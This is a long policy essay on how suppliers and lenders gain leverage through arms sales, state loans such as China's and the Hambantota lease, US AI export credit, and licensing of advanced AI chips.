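Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973 and lost a great deal of equipment. Moscow then used the leverage it had held back in 1972. A 1980 chronology by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, records that Sadat complained in January 1975 that Moscow would not replace the losses or supply new weapons. Talks on rescheduling Egypt's debts failed in late 1975. Moscow also refused to supply spare parts for Egypt's MiG fighters and forbade India to supply them, according to TIME's *Diplomacy*. However, observers quoted in JTA's *Sadat's Move Seen as Effort to Influence U.S. Public Opinion* believed that some Soviet parts were still arriving.

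Moscow's attempt to pressure Egypt by stopping arms supplies failed because it removed Egypt's main reasons to honour the rest of the relationship. In March 1976 Sadat asked parliament to end the treaty of friendship with Moscow, and then he cancelled the Soviet navy's port rights. The navy's last five warships left Alexandria on 15 April. In September 1977 he declared a ten-year moratorium on repaying Egypt's $4 billion military debt to the Soviet Union.

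Egypt gained the upper hand over the Soviet Union, but it did so by making large concessions to the United States. Sadat announced in April 1974 that Egypt would no longer rely on Soviet arms, and a senior American official said the next day that Washington had no current plans to sell it any. China sent 30 MiG engines, France sold Mirage fighters, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait each gave $300 million in early 1976. The first lethal American equipment, seven F-4 fighters and 50 armoured personnel carriers, arrived only in September 1979, after Sadat had signed a peace treaty with Israel. In April 1980 American forces used the Egyptian air base at Qina for their attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran.

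### Iran and the promise of 1972

The Shah of Iran, Mohammed Reza Pahlavi, got more from the United States without breaking with it. Washington wanted a friendly power to protect the Persian Gulf after Britain withdrew its forces in 1971. It also had intelligence facilities in Iran, and Iranian orders helped its balance of payments. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1972, Volume E–4, Iran and Iraq* reports that the US embassy in Tehran warned of dire consequences if Washington thwarted the Shah, and that officials expected him to buy elsewhere what they refused to sell. The threat was believable because he had briefly explored buying advanced Soviet arms in the 1960s.

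The Defense Department saw little military need for much of what the Shah of Iran requested. The State Department answered that supplying him was the best way to control him, because he would trust American advisers and let them set priorities. In 1972 its own intelligence bureau found little evidence that he paid much attention to the advisers. He had come to treat them mainly as a useful way to reach American manufacturers.

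In Tehran in May 1972, Nixon promised to sell the Shah any weapon he wanted short of the atomic bomb, although his advisers had counselled him to avoid commitments on the F-14 and F-15 fighters and to refuse laser-guided bombs. In July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, instructed the State and Defense Departments to leave decisions on buying equipment "primarily" to the Iranian government (Kissinger, 1972, *Follow-up on the President's Talk with the Shah of Iran*). He reasoned that discouraging the Shah only sent him to other sellers.

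The instruction changed how officials handled later requests. In *Redeye Missile for Iran*, Miklos, Schiff and Dickman told a superior about a draft recommendation to release the Redeye, a missile that one soldier can fire at an aircraft. The draft's two main grounds were that Iran strongly wanted the missile and that Kissinger's memorandum called for responsiveness. The buyer normally gives reasons for a sale, but the promise had left officials looking for reasons to refuse.

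Iranian arms purchases rose from about $150 million in 1971 to about $3 billion in 1973, according to *Beyond the Blank Cheque* (McGlinchey and Moran, 2016). The paper attributes Nixon's promise to sell arms to the Shah mainly to the Nixon Doctrine, under which capable allies would pay for their own defence so that American troops could stay at home. Nixon's friendship with the Shah and the money from the sales also favoured the promise, and the documents don't show clearly which reason mattered most.

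The Shah's disagreements with Washington are a better test of his leverage than the arms sales themselves, because Washington wanted Iran armed. He resumed opium production in 1969 and rejected American requests for help in controlling it. When Washington asked him for all 90 of his F-5A fighters for South Vietnam in 1972, he handed over 32 and insisted on more advanced replacements. In December 1973 he led the oil exporters' push for much higher prices, which also helped to pay for his weapons.

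The Ford administration deflected some members of Congress who wanted to use arms sales to force oil prices down, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on Iran and Iraq from 1973 to 1976. It also deflected attempts to use the sales to improve human rights, and the embassy advised Iranian officials on how to present their record more favourably. Kissinger told colleagues in late 1974 that the Shah was with them "on everything but oil and there he only wants money." In return, the Shah stayed out of the Arab oil embargo after the 1973 war and secretly kept supplying Israel with fuel.

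President Jimmy Carter tried to moderate the Shah's requests, but in 1977 he sold Iran more arms than the United States had in any earlier year, according to The National Interest's *How the Shah Entangled America*. Years of deferring to the Shah left Washington exposed when he fell. In early 1979 the Iranian government cancelled, or the Pentagon reduced, about $10.6 billion of Iran's $12.6 billion in undelivered orders, according to the GAO's *Financial and Legal Implications of Iran's Cancellation of Arms Purchase Agreements* (1979). The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, suggested making foreign buyers deposit enough in advance to cover the cost of cancelling.

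### Pakistan's undelivered F-16s

The United States withheld aircraft from Pakistan once it needed the country less. In the 1980s Pakistan was its main partner in arming the Afghan resistance to Soviet occupation, and received 40 F-16 fighters. But Congress wanted to stop Pakistan from building a nuclear weapon, and in 1985 it passed the Pressler amendment, which barred military sales and aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this every year until October 1990, when Bush decided that he could not.

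Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Many Pakistanis concluded that Washington had ignored their country's nuclear programme for as long as that was useful. American officials said that Pakistan had taken further steps towards a weapon in 1990, which left the president no lawful choice. The two explanations are compatible, since a president still supplying a war might have interpreted the same evidence more generously.

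By then Pakistan had ordered 71 more F-16s, according to FlightGlobal, and Washington withheld the 28 that were due. Accounts differ on how many of the 28 Pakistan had paid for. *U.S. to Repay Pakistan for Undelivered F-16s* (Arms Control Today, 1998) reports that it paid $658 million for all of them. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (1995) claimed that American taxpayers had funded 11 and that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for the other 17.

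The stoppage did Washington little harm at first, but it did not end Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan bought missiles from China and in 1999 agreed to develop a fighter, the JF-17, with Chinese help. Although these were poor substitutes for F-16s, Pakistan did not give way, because its government thought it needed the bomb to deter India, which has much larger conventional forces. Without the aircraft, the gap in conventional forces grew, which if anything made the bomb more valuable to Pakistan. Pakistan would also have gained nothing under the law from partial concessions. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests the same month.

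Seven months later Washington repaid most of the money. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998), Pakistan dropped a claim of $463.7 million in exchange for $324.6 million from a Treasury fund for legal disputes, a refund of about $2.3 million, and up to $140 million in goods, including wheat worth about $60 million. Washington had already reimbursed $157 million, so Pakistan recovered about $624 million in all, nearly a decade after paying, with more than a fifth of it in goods.

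After the attacks of September 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan's help, this time for a war in Afghanistan, and in 2005 it agreed to resume selling F-16s. The new conditions concerned the aircraft themselves. Pakistan needed American approval to fly them outside its own airspace and had to comply fully with a security plan before delivery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawmakers Scold Administration Over F-16 Sale to Pakistan*. Pakistan accepted these terms, although it had refused to give up its nuclear programme for a similar offer. It still depends on American support for the fleet, and the Trump administration has proposed a $686 million upgrade to keep the aircraft flying until 2040, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Notifies Congress Of $686 Million F-16 Upgrade Package For Pakistan*.

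### Turkey's Russian missiles

In December 2017 Turkey signed a contract for the Russian S-400 air defence system, reportedly worth $2.5 billion. Turkey was also a partner in the programme for the F-35, the most advanced American fighter available for export, and planned to buy 100 of them. Washington feared that operating S-400 radars near the F-35, with Russian technicians on hand, would help Moscow learn how to detect the fighter, so Washington threatened to expel Turkey from the programme unless it gave up the Russian system.

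The US threat to remove Turkey from the F-35 program if it bought Russian S-400 missiles was expensive to carry out, because Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, estimated that moving this work elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million, and that Turkish industry would lose over $9 billion in expected business. The first S-400 components arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal. In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on the Turkish government's arms procurement agency.

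Turkey kept the Russian missiles. Its government says it turned to Russia because Washington would not sell it the Patriot system on acceptable terms, and President Donald Trump publicly took its side in 2019. Other American officials replied that they had made serious offers, but that Turkey had insisted on technology transfers they were unwilling to provide. Some analysts think the failed coup of July 2016 mattered more than the terms of the Patriot offer. Rebel pilots had bombed Ankara in F-16s, so President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan may have wanted air defences that could treat NATO-type aircraft as hostile. If so, the Patriot was never a full substitute, and a lower price would not have changed his mind.

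Turkey test-fired the S-400 in October 2020 but has not publicly brought it into regular service or connected it to NATO's air defences. American pressure may explain this, though Turkey also had military reasons not to connect the system to a network containing allied secrets.

Withholding arms did work in a later dispute, over a narrower demand. In 2021 Turkey requested 40 new F-16s and kits to upgrade 79 older ones. Leading members of Congress refused to let the sale proceed while Turkey was blocking Sweden's entry into NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Swedish membership on 23 January 2024, and three days later the State Department notified Congress of a sale worth up to $23 billion. Turkey also had leverage, because Sweden couldn't join without its consent, and it obtained Swedish concessions on arms exports and counterterrorism before it gave way. The bargain succeeded because Turkey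 cared much less about Swedish membership than Washington did, and because Congress could lift its hold on the sale almost at once.

### Saudi Arabia after the Khashoggi murder

On 2 October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who lived in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. According to the Cato Institute, Saudi Arabia bought $25.8 billion of American arms between 2002 and 2016, more than any other country, and in 2017 Trump announced a further deal of up to $110 billion. Saudi aircraft were bombing Yemen, where Saudi Arabia had intervened against the Houthi movement in 2015.

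The US government was divided. Many members of Congress wanted to punish Riyadh for Jamal Khashoggi's murder and end American involvement in the war in Yemen. Trump wanted the orders, Saudi help against Iran and low oil prices. In November 2018 he argued that Russia and China would benefit most if he cancelled the contracts. Congress voted in 2019 to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but he vetoed the measures.

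His argument assumed that Riyadh could easily change suppliers. *Many Arms and Little Influence in the Middle East* (Cohen and Hoffman 2023) disputes this. It argues that neither Russia nor China is able or willing to take over as the region's protector, and that governments there know how costly it would be to replace American weapons wholesale. Those governments court Moscow and Beijing to make Washington anxious. The point about replacing weapons seems right for the Saudi air force, which relies heavily on American F-15s. Riyadh could do the United States more harm through oil and lost contracts than by buying Chinese jets.

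In February 2021, President Joe Biden ended US support for offensive operations in Yemen and halted two sales of precision bombs to Saudi Arabia, together worth about $770 million. His administration kept approving sales of weapons it classed as defensive, including $650 million of air-to-air missiles in November 2021 and about $3 billion of Patriot interceptors in August 2022. The ban therefore covered a small part of the trade and did not threaten Saudi air defence.

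Saudi air strikes in Yemen stopped after a truce in April 2022. The restrictions may have contributed, since they reduced the supply of bombs and signalled that American patience was limited. But Houthi missiles had also begun to hit Saudi oil installations, and Riyadh had been looking for a way out of an unsuccessful war. In October 2022 Riyadh joined Russia and other exporters in cutting oil production targets by two million barrels a day, despite American objections. Biden promised consequences but left the main arms relationship intact.

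In August 2024 the Biden administration lifted its restrictions on selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia. Officials gave the calm in Yemen as the reason, while critics pointed to the oil price after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to Biden's hope that Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel. In 2025 Trump announced an arms package of nearly $142 billion and said he would sell the kingdom F-35s. By then, no senior Saudi leader had been punished for the murder of Jamal Khashoggi.

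### The UAE, the F-35 and Huawei

The UAE recognised Israel in September 2020, and the Trump administration agreed soon afterwards to sell the UAE F-35s. In November the State Department notified Congress of a package worth $23.4 billion, including 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion. Both sides signed on 20 January 2021, hours before Trump left office.

The Biden administration reviewed the sale and let it proceed in principle, but wanted further assurances, mainly about China. Emirati telephone networks used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and American officials feared it could help Beijing gather intelligence on the F-35s. The Americans reportedly wanted the equipment removed within about four years, before the first jets arrived, while Emirati officials wanted more time and an affordable replacement.

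On 3 December 2021 the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for about €14 billion. Eleven days later it suspended talks with the United States on buying the F-35. An Emirati official blamed technical requirements, restrictions on how the country could use the aircraft, and a cost-benefit analysis. American officials put more stress on Huawei's role in the country's telephone network and on Chinese military activity there. These explanations overlap, because many of the restrictions were meant to keep the aircraft's secrets from China. The timing suggests that the Rafale gave the UAE an acceptable alternative. It lacks the F-35's stealth, but France did not require the UAE to rebuild its telephone network.

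Neither side clearly won the F-35 dispute. The UAE kept its Huawei equipment and went without the jets. Washington lost a large sale but kept the Emirati recognition of Israel that had made the sale possible. American warnings did have some effect elsewhere. In 2021 the UAE reportedly stopped construction at a Chinese-run port near Abu Dhabi after American officials told it that Beijing was building a military facility there, though this was a far smaller concession than replacing a national network. The dispute over Chinese equipment came up again in the negotiations over AI chips.

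### The six cases compared

| Case | What the supplier wanted | Buyer's alternative | Cost to the supplier of stopping | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1972–79 | Influence, ports and air bases | Western, Chinese and Gulf help, slow to arrive | High: its Mediterranean facilities | Moscow eventually withheld arms and lost the ports; Egypt turned to Washington |
| Iran, 1972–79 | A strong ally in the Gulf, intelligence sites, sales | Other arms sellers | High | The Shah bought what he liked and raised oil prices; his successors cancelled most orders |
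| Pakistan, 1990–98 | No nuclear weapon | China, with weaker aircraft | Low after 1989, plus repayment | Washington withheld the F-16s; Pakistan tested a bomb |
| Turkey, 2017–24 | No Russian S-400 | The S-400 itself; later, European fighters | Moderate: F-35 parts | Turkey lost the F-35 and kept the missiles, but admitted Sweden to NATO and was offered F-16s |
| Saudi Arabia, 2018–24 | Divided: accountability and an end to the Yemen war, or orders and oil | Few for its main aircraft | High: contracts, oil, policy on Iran | Washington withheld some bombs, then resumed sales |
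| UAE, 2020–21 | Removal of Huawei, limits on Chinese access | French Rafales | Moderate: $10.4 billion in aircraft | Talks stopped; Huawei stayed |

How badly a buyer needed weapons does not reliably show who prevailed. Egypt in 1972 and Saudi Arabia in 2018 both depended heavily on their suppliers, yet both defied them, and the suppliers did not immediately cut off all arms. The suppliers also had something to lose, such as a naval base or a friendly oil producer. The United States was more willing to withhold aircraft from Pakistan after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, when it no longer needed Pakistan as a route for supporting the war there.

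Withholding arms seldom reversed a decision that the buyer considered vital or had already made. Pakistan kept its nuclear weapons, Turkey kept its Russian missiles, and Moscow's refusal to rearm Egypt hastened the Soviet navy's loss of access to Egyptian ports. Suppliers did better when they made limited demands that the buyer could accept without great sacrifice, and when they had not yet delivered the arms. The clearest example is Turkey's vote to admit Sweden to NATO, followed by the security terms that Pakistan accepted for its later F-16s.

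Buyers that defied their suppliers were usually worse equipped for years. Egypt waited more than five years for American fighters, and Pakistan got most of its money back but not the 28 aircraft. Turkey has since turned to Europe for fighters and is developing its own, the Kaan, but the prototype flies on American engines, which Washington could still withhold.

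## Do loans and export credit give the lender influence?

In 1977 Egypt stopped repaying its military debt to the Soviet Union, which shows the basic weakness of lending as a source of influence. An air force needs spare parts from its supplier for decades, but a government that has spent a loan needs nothing more from the lender unless it wants to borrow again. No bankruptcy court exists for states, and most of a state's assets are inside its own borders, where a lender can't easily seize them. Lenders therefore try to write contracts that preserve some leverage after the loan is paid out.

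### What the contract lets the lender do

China's government is the world's largest official creditor, and its state banks rarely publish their loan contracts. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 that had become public. The contracts, signed between 2000 and 2020, were for loans totalling $36.6 billion to governments and state bodies in 24 developing countries. Two state banks, China Eximbank and China Development Bank, made 84 of the loans. The researchers compared these contracts with 142 between Cameroon and 28 other lenders, because Cameroon was the only developing country they knew of that published all its project loans.

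The 100 contracts cover only about 5 per cent of China's estimated lending, and they are not a random sample. But each Chinese lender uses much the same contract for every borrower, so the shares are probably a fair guide to other loans from the two big banks.

| Term | What it allows | Chinese contracts | Comparison contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special revenue account | The lender can take repayment from the borrower's income | 30%, covering 55% of the money | 3 of 142 |
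| Cross-default | The lender can demand full repayment if the borrower defaults on another debt | 98% | All commercial banks, 62% of OECD governments, 11% of multilateral lenders |
| "No Paris Club" | The borrower promises to keep the loan out of joint debt relief | About 74% | None |
| Policy change | The lender can end the loan after significant changes in law or policy | Over 90% | Standard for banks, rare for governments |
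| Borrower's duty of secrecy | The borrower may not reveal the terms | All since 2014 | 2 of 142 |

A $1 billion loan to Ecuador in 2010 shows how a revenue account works. Ecuador's state oil company agreed to sell PetroChina at least 15,000 barrels of crude oil a day, plus fuel oil. PetroChina paid for the oil into an account at China Development Bank, and the Ecuadorian company could withdraw money only as a separate agreement allowed. If Ecuador fell behind on this loan or any other debt to the bank, the bank could take what it was due from the account.

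Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *How China Collateralizes*, found that almost half of China's lending to public borrowers in developing countries, about $420 billion in 57 countries, was backed by some form of collateral. The lenders seldom took ports or power stations. They preferred cash, usually from exports such as copper or cocoa that were unrelated to the project.

Cross-default clauses, which let a lender treat a loan as in default if the borrower defaults on another debt, are common in commercial lending, where they protect a creditor from being repaid after others. China Development Bank has used them more broadly. Its $2 billion loan for an Argentine railway allowed it to cancel if Argentina defaulted on or cancelled a $4.7 billion loan for two dams in Patagonia. When a new Argentine government tried to stop the dams on environmental grounds in 2016, the bank threatened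 to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly backed down. Argentina's central bank also relied on a currency swap with Beijing, so the clause may not have been the only pressure.

Other clauses concern the borrower's foreign policy. Loans that China Development Bank made without partners treat the end of diplomatic relations with China as a default, so a borrower that recognised Taiwan could have to repay everything at once. Two Indian loans to Cameroon had a similar term, so this is not unique to China. Policy-change clauses are standard when a private bank needs protection from new sanctions or regulations, but when the lender is state-owned, its owner may be the one changing the policy.

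Keeping loan terms secret helps the lender in a crisis because other creditors can't tell how much the borrower owes or who gets paid first. After journalists published a video revealing the terms of an Ecuadorian loan, China Development Bank demanded an investigation into the leak and hinted that future finance was at risk.

Anna Gelpern, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Devex in *How does China lend?* that no single clause in China's loan contracts was a "smoking gun" and that the bargaining power came from the clauses combined. It is uncertain how much power they give, because she and her co-authors did not study enforcement systematically. They thought a court in a major financial centre would probably refuse to enforce several of the terms, including the promise to stay out of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that renegotiates debts together. Governments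 short of cash have often redirected money that should have gone into special accounts, though this is harder when the money comes from oil sold to the lender's own country.

A lender may also choose not to use a clause. Russia's 2013 loan to Ukraine apparently let Russia demand early repayment because of Ukraine's unpaid gas bills, but Russia sued only after Ukraine stopped paying on the loan itself.

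### Hambantota

In 2017 Sri Lanka leased its southern port of Hambantota for 99 years to China Merchants Port, a Chinese state-controlled company. China Eximbank had financed the port's construction. The lease became the standard example of "debt-trap diplomacy", the claim that Beijing lends poor countries more than they can repay so that it can seize strategic assets.

Early reports encouraged this reading. *Sri Lanka Signs $1.1 Billion China Port Deal*, by Sirilal and Aneez of Reuters, described the lease as part of a plan to convert $6 billion of Chinese loans into equity. At the handover, the prime minister called it "the beginning of our debt settlement", according to Dawn's *Sri Lanka hands over debt-laden port to Chinese owner*.

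But the lease of Hambantota port cancelled no debt. Sri Lanka still had to repay five China Eximbank loans for the port on unchanged terms (The Diplomat, *The Hambantota Port Deal*, 2020). For *Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s* (2022), Moramudali and Panduwawala obtained the loan agreements from Sri Lanka's finance ministry and found that the port was not collateral and that no clause let the bank seize assets. Repayments on the port loans were 2.4 per cent of the government's foreign debt repayments in the year of the lease. The country was short of foreign currency for wider reasons, and the proceeds of the lease went into its reserves.

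The lease did transfer control. China Merchants Port paid about $974 million for 85 per cent of the main port company and agreed to put another $146 million towards expansion. According to AidData's *CDB provides $500 million loan to CMPort Holdings*, Sri Lanka can buy back a fifth of the port company's shares within ten years, if the parties agree on terms. It can also buy all the shares China Merchants Port holds, after 70 years at a price set by a valuer, or after 80 years for one dollar a share. China Development Bank helped to finance China Merchants Port's purchase with a $500 million loan.

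So a milder version of the accusation still holds. A government that needed dollars sold long-term control of a loss-making port to a company owned by its largest bilateral creditor. The contracts did not require the sale, and the government had been looking for a private operator since 2014.

The first loan, for $307 million, is better evidence of leverage, though not of a political concession. China Eximbank agreed in 2007 to charge 0.9 percentage points above LIBOR, then the main benchmark interest rate. A year later it asked for 2 points above LIBOR or a fixed 6.3 per cent. Sri Lanka's finance ministry recommended the fixed rate, saying that finding other finance for so large a project "is not an option". LIBOR then collapsed, and in 2009 the original terms would have cost about 2 per cent. The bank got better terms because the borrower had no other lender and President Mahinda Rajapaksa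 had promised the port to voters in his home district.

### When the lender needs the borrower

A large unpaid loan can give the borrower influence over the lender. Suppose a state bank has lent 100 and expects to recover 30 if the borrower defaults. The borrower asks for another 20 to keep going. The bank gains by agreeing if it then expects to get back more than 50 of the 120, since refusing would leave it with the 30 and the 20 it didn't lend. A new lender would want its whole 20 back and might well refuse. The borrower can therefore get money from its existing lender that nobody else would lend, because it already owes that lender so much.

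China faced this problem in Venezuela, to which it had lent more than $50 billion from 2007, mostly to be repaid in oil. After the oil price fell in 2014, Venezuela had to ship far more barrels to cover the same debt, and Beijing reportedly let it pay only interest for a time. Declaring a default would have put the oil shipments at risk and made the losses public. But China also lent Venezuela little new money after that, which limited how much more pressure Venezuela could put on it.

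An unpaid lender still has some power if the borrower needs its cooperation. When Sri Lanka defaulted in April 2022, it owed Chinese lenders $7.4 billion, nearly a fifth of its public external debt. China couldn't collect, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would not release a rescue loan until the main creditors had promised to ease their terms. IMF staff agreed on the loan in September 2022, but the IMF's board approved it only in March 2023, after China Eximbank had given a sufficient promise.

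### Paying for votes

Unlike a lender, a donor doesn't need its money back, so it can simply stop giving. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker tested whether the United States uses aid to buy influence on the UN Security Council. Ten of the council's fifteen members serve two-year terms, so they could compare aid to the same country before, during and after its term.

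American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held a seat on the UN Security Council, and aid from the UN itself rose by 8 per cent. The typical developing country on the Council got an extra $16 million a year from the United States, and about $45 million in years when the Council was prominent in the news. Aid fell back almost as soon as the term ended.

The timing of the aid makes it unlikely that the recipients had suddenly become poorer or more deserving. It fits Wagner's argument that a concession has to be worth more to the side that gains it than to the side that gives it up. Washington values a vote in the Security Council much more than one in the General Assembly, and it gave more aid when the vote mattered more. The study is weaker evidence that aid changed how governments voted, because a government that would have voted with the United States anyway could have received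 the same money. Aid also does not always win the vote. Yemen was receiving about $70 million a year from Washington when it voted in 1990 against the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Washington then cut the aid.

### The American AI Exports Program

Export credit is a loan, guarantee or insurance policy that a government provides to help foreign customers buy from its country's companies. President Donald Trump applied it to AI in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order aims to spread American AI and reduce other countries' reliance on technology from foreign adversaries.

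The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which groups of companies offer together. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department in charge, requires five layers:

- hardware designed for AI
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses

A government could thus buy a complete health or tax system without having to assemble it from separate suppliers.

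The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) and the US International Development Finance Corporation provide finance for the sales, while the State Department and the US Trade and Development Agency help to arrange deals, as IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* promises selected consortia faster processing of export licences at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A government that controls both the licence and the loan can offer a foreign buyer a combination that neither Nvidia nor a commercial bank could offer alone.

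For a small purchase, such as cloud services or security software, EXIM would typically insure the seller or guarantee the buyer's loan. It could lend directly for a foreign data centre, according to Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026). In May 2026 EXIM announced looser rules on American content for AI technology that the Commerce Department has designated, though it still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the bank had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity but had not disclosed how much it would set aside for AI or what interest rate it would charge.

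By November 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications and chosen 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. Selection brings government support but no contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The department was due to open a second route on 30 November for companies that already have a particular foreign deal in view. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because a September 2026 order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

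The actual lending has been far smaller. The clearest case is a $66 million guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire. EXIM (2025) approved it in August 2025, two months before the programme began, and EXIM (2026) described the centre the following May as not yet complete. It will hold the government's digital services, which is useful but very different from training frontier models. It is too early to judge whether American AI credit changes what borrowers do.

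*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The bargaining model supports this argument, since a loan gives the lender leverage only to the extent that it is better than the buyer's other sources of money. The Gulf states, which have promised to invest vast sums in the United States, hardly need EXIM credit. Poorer governments do need it but buy much less frontier AI, so the credit is likely to give Washington the most influence over governments that buy little.

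### Rival lenders, and how similar the terms are

The UAE needs American permission to buy advanced chips, yet it already lends to foreign governments for AI. Abu Dhabi's export office set aside $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, and by November 2026 it had received inquiries for more than that and was deploying over 10 per cent of the money, according to Gulf News' *Demand tops $1bn for UAE's AI for Development initiative in Africa*. When an Emirati company signs a contract with an African buyer, the office lends directly to the buyer's government, an arrangement called buyer's credit. China Eximbank financed the first phase of Sri Lanka's Hambantota port the same way.

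China has lent for digital infrastructure for much longer. Of the 100 Chinese contracts that Gelpern and her co-authors studied, 13 financed communications projects, compared with 2 of the 142 from other lenders. In 2011 China Eximbank lent to Sierra Leone for a security information system. The contract let the bank treat a natural disaster, war or unrest as a default if it thought the project was in danger, so it could demand repayment during the crisis. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and equipment from Huawei, and its president told officials to move government data there from servers abroad.

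Like these loans, American AI credit uses a state bank's financing to get foreign governments to buy from the lending country's companies. EXIM's easier terms depend on a designation by the Commerce Department, which also decides on export licences, so a government that quarrelled with Washington could put both its financing and its chip supply at risk. Chinese banks get a similar effect by linking one loan to another.

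EXIM lists guarantees, direct loans and content rules, but does not mention harsher terms such as revenue accounts, secrecy or a default if diplomatic relations end. The United States belongs to the Paris Club, so it would have little reason to ask borrowers to stay out of it. But almost no government publishes its loan contracts in full, and the United States has used a revenue account before. Its emergency loan to Mexico in the 1990s required the proceeds of Mexican oil exports to pass through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

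Any lender financing AI equipment may want such accounts. Chips lose value quickly and a government data centre earns little foreign currency, so neither the chips nor the revenue is good security for a ten-year loan. If Washington lent a government the money for a data centre and then refused it replacement chips during a dispute, the borrower would have less reason to repay. If EXIM had guaranteed a bank's loan instead, it would have to pay the bank after a default, and the United States would bear part of the cost of withholding the chips.

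## How does the United States decide who may buy advanced AI chips?

When a foreign government wants American AI chips, the exporter applies for the license. The exporter may be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor in a third country, because US rules still apply to the chips after they leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides, usually after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The government has to make its case through its supplier or through diplomats.

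### How a licence works

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. If a server maker wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre that a Malaysian company owns, for example, the answer depends on the chips, where the data centre is, who will use them and for what. If the sale does need a licence, officials judge the application under a review policy.

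The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled goods into numbered categories, and most advanced AI chips fall into one called 3A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8), well inside the controlled range.

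**Destination.** Until November 2026, selling advanced AI chips to any buyer in about 40 countries required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The requirement now covers about 45 countries, including Malaysia, which it did not cover before.

**End user.** A company needs a licence for these chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of states under a US arms embargo. If the Malaysian owner were a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, BIS would treat it much like the parent.

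BIS can also restrict a sale to an otherwise acceptable buyer if the chips will be used for a forbidden purpose. The restriction applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of that purpose, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS can also impose the restriction on a single company by telling it that a particular sale carries too much risk (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

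**Review policy.** Under a presumption of denial, BIS denies a license unless the applicant has an unusually good reason. Under a presumption of approval, which now applies to most chip sales to the UAE, it normally approves the license. Case-by-case review, which would apply to the Malaysian sale, has no presumption either way.

### What officials can trade

Case-by-case review gives officials the most leverage because they can approve this year's shipment and leave next year's undecided until the buyer's government has done something they want. For Malaysia and four other countries, BIS will consider the country's export control system and its cooperation with BIS, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A private company's application can therefore depend on how its government behaves.

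If a published rule lets any buyer with a certain standard of security buy chips, officials can't also ask a buyer that meets the standard for an investment or a diplomatic favour. The buyer can plan a data centre around the rule. When the standard is undisclosed, the buyer can't tell whether one concession will be enough, which gives it a reason to look for another supplier.

Rules constrain officials only loosely, however. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change them without prior notice or public comment. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign parties. Less than two months later, it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The White House had announced the suspension as part of a trade truce in which China suspended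 new controls on rare earths. Washington had thus traded away a published rule, but the rule affected thousands of companies at once, so a similar trade would be a clumsy way to reward a single buyer.

Discretion also exposes officials to pressure from foreign governments. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If that is right, China influenced a decision that was legally Washington's alone. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for China, which would make such quiet delays harder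 but would also make presidents less certain of delivering chips they promise Beijing.

### From the China controls to the diffusion rule

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing two versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, whose connections to other chips were slow enough to escape the limits. It could do this legally because BIS had published the limits. The rules of October 2023 covered both chips. Those rules also kept the China-wide requirement and added products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

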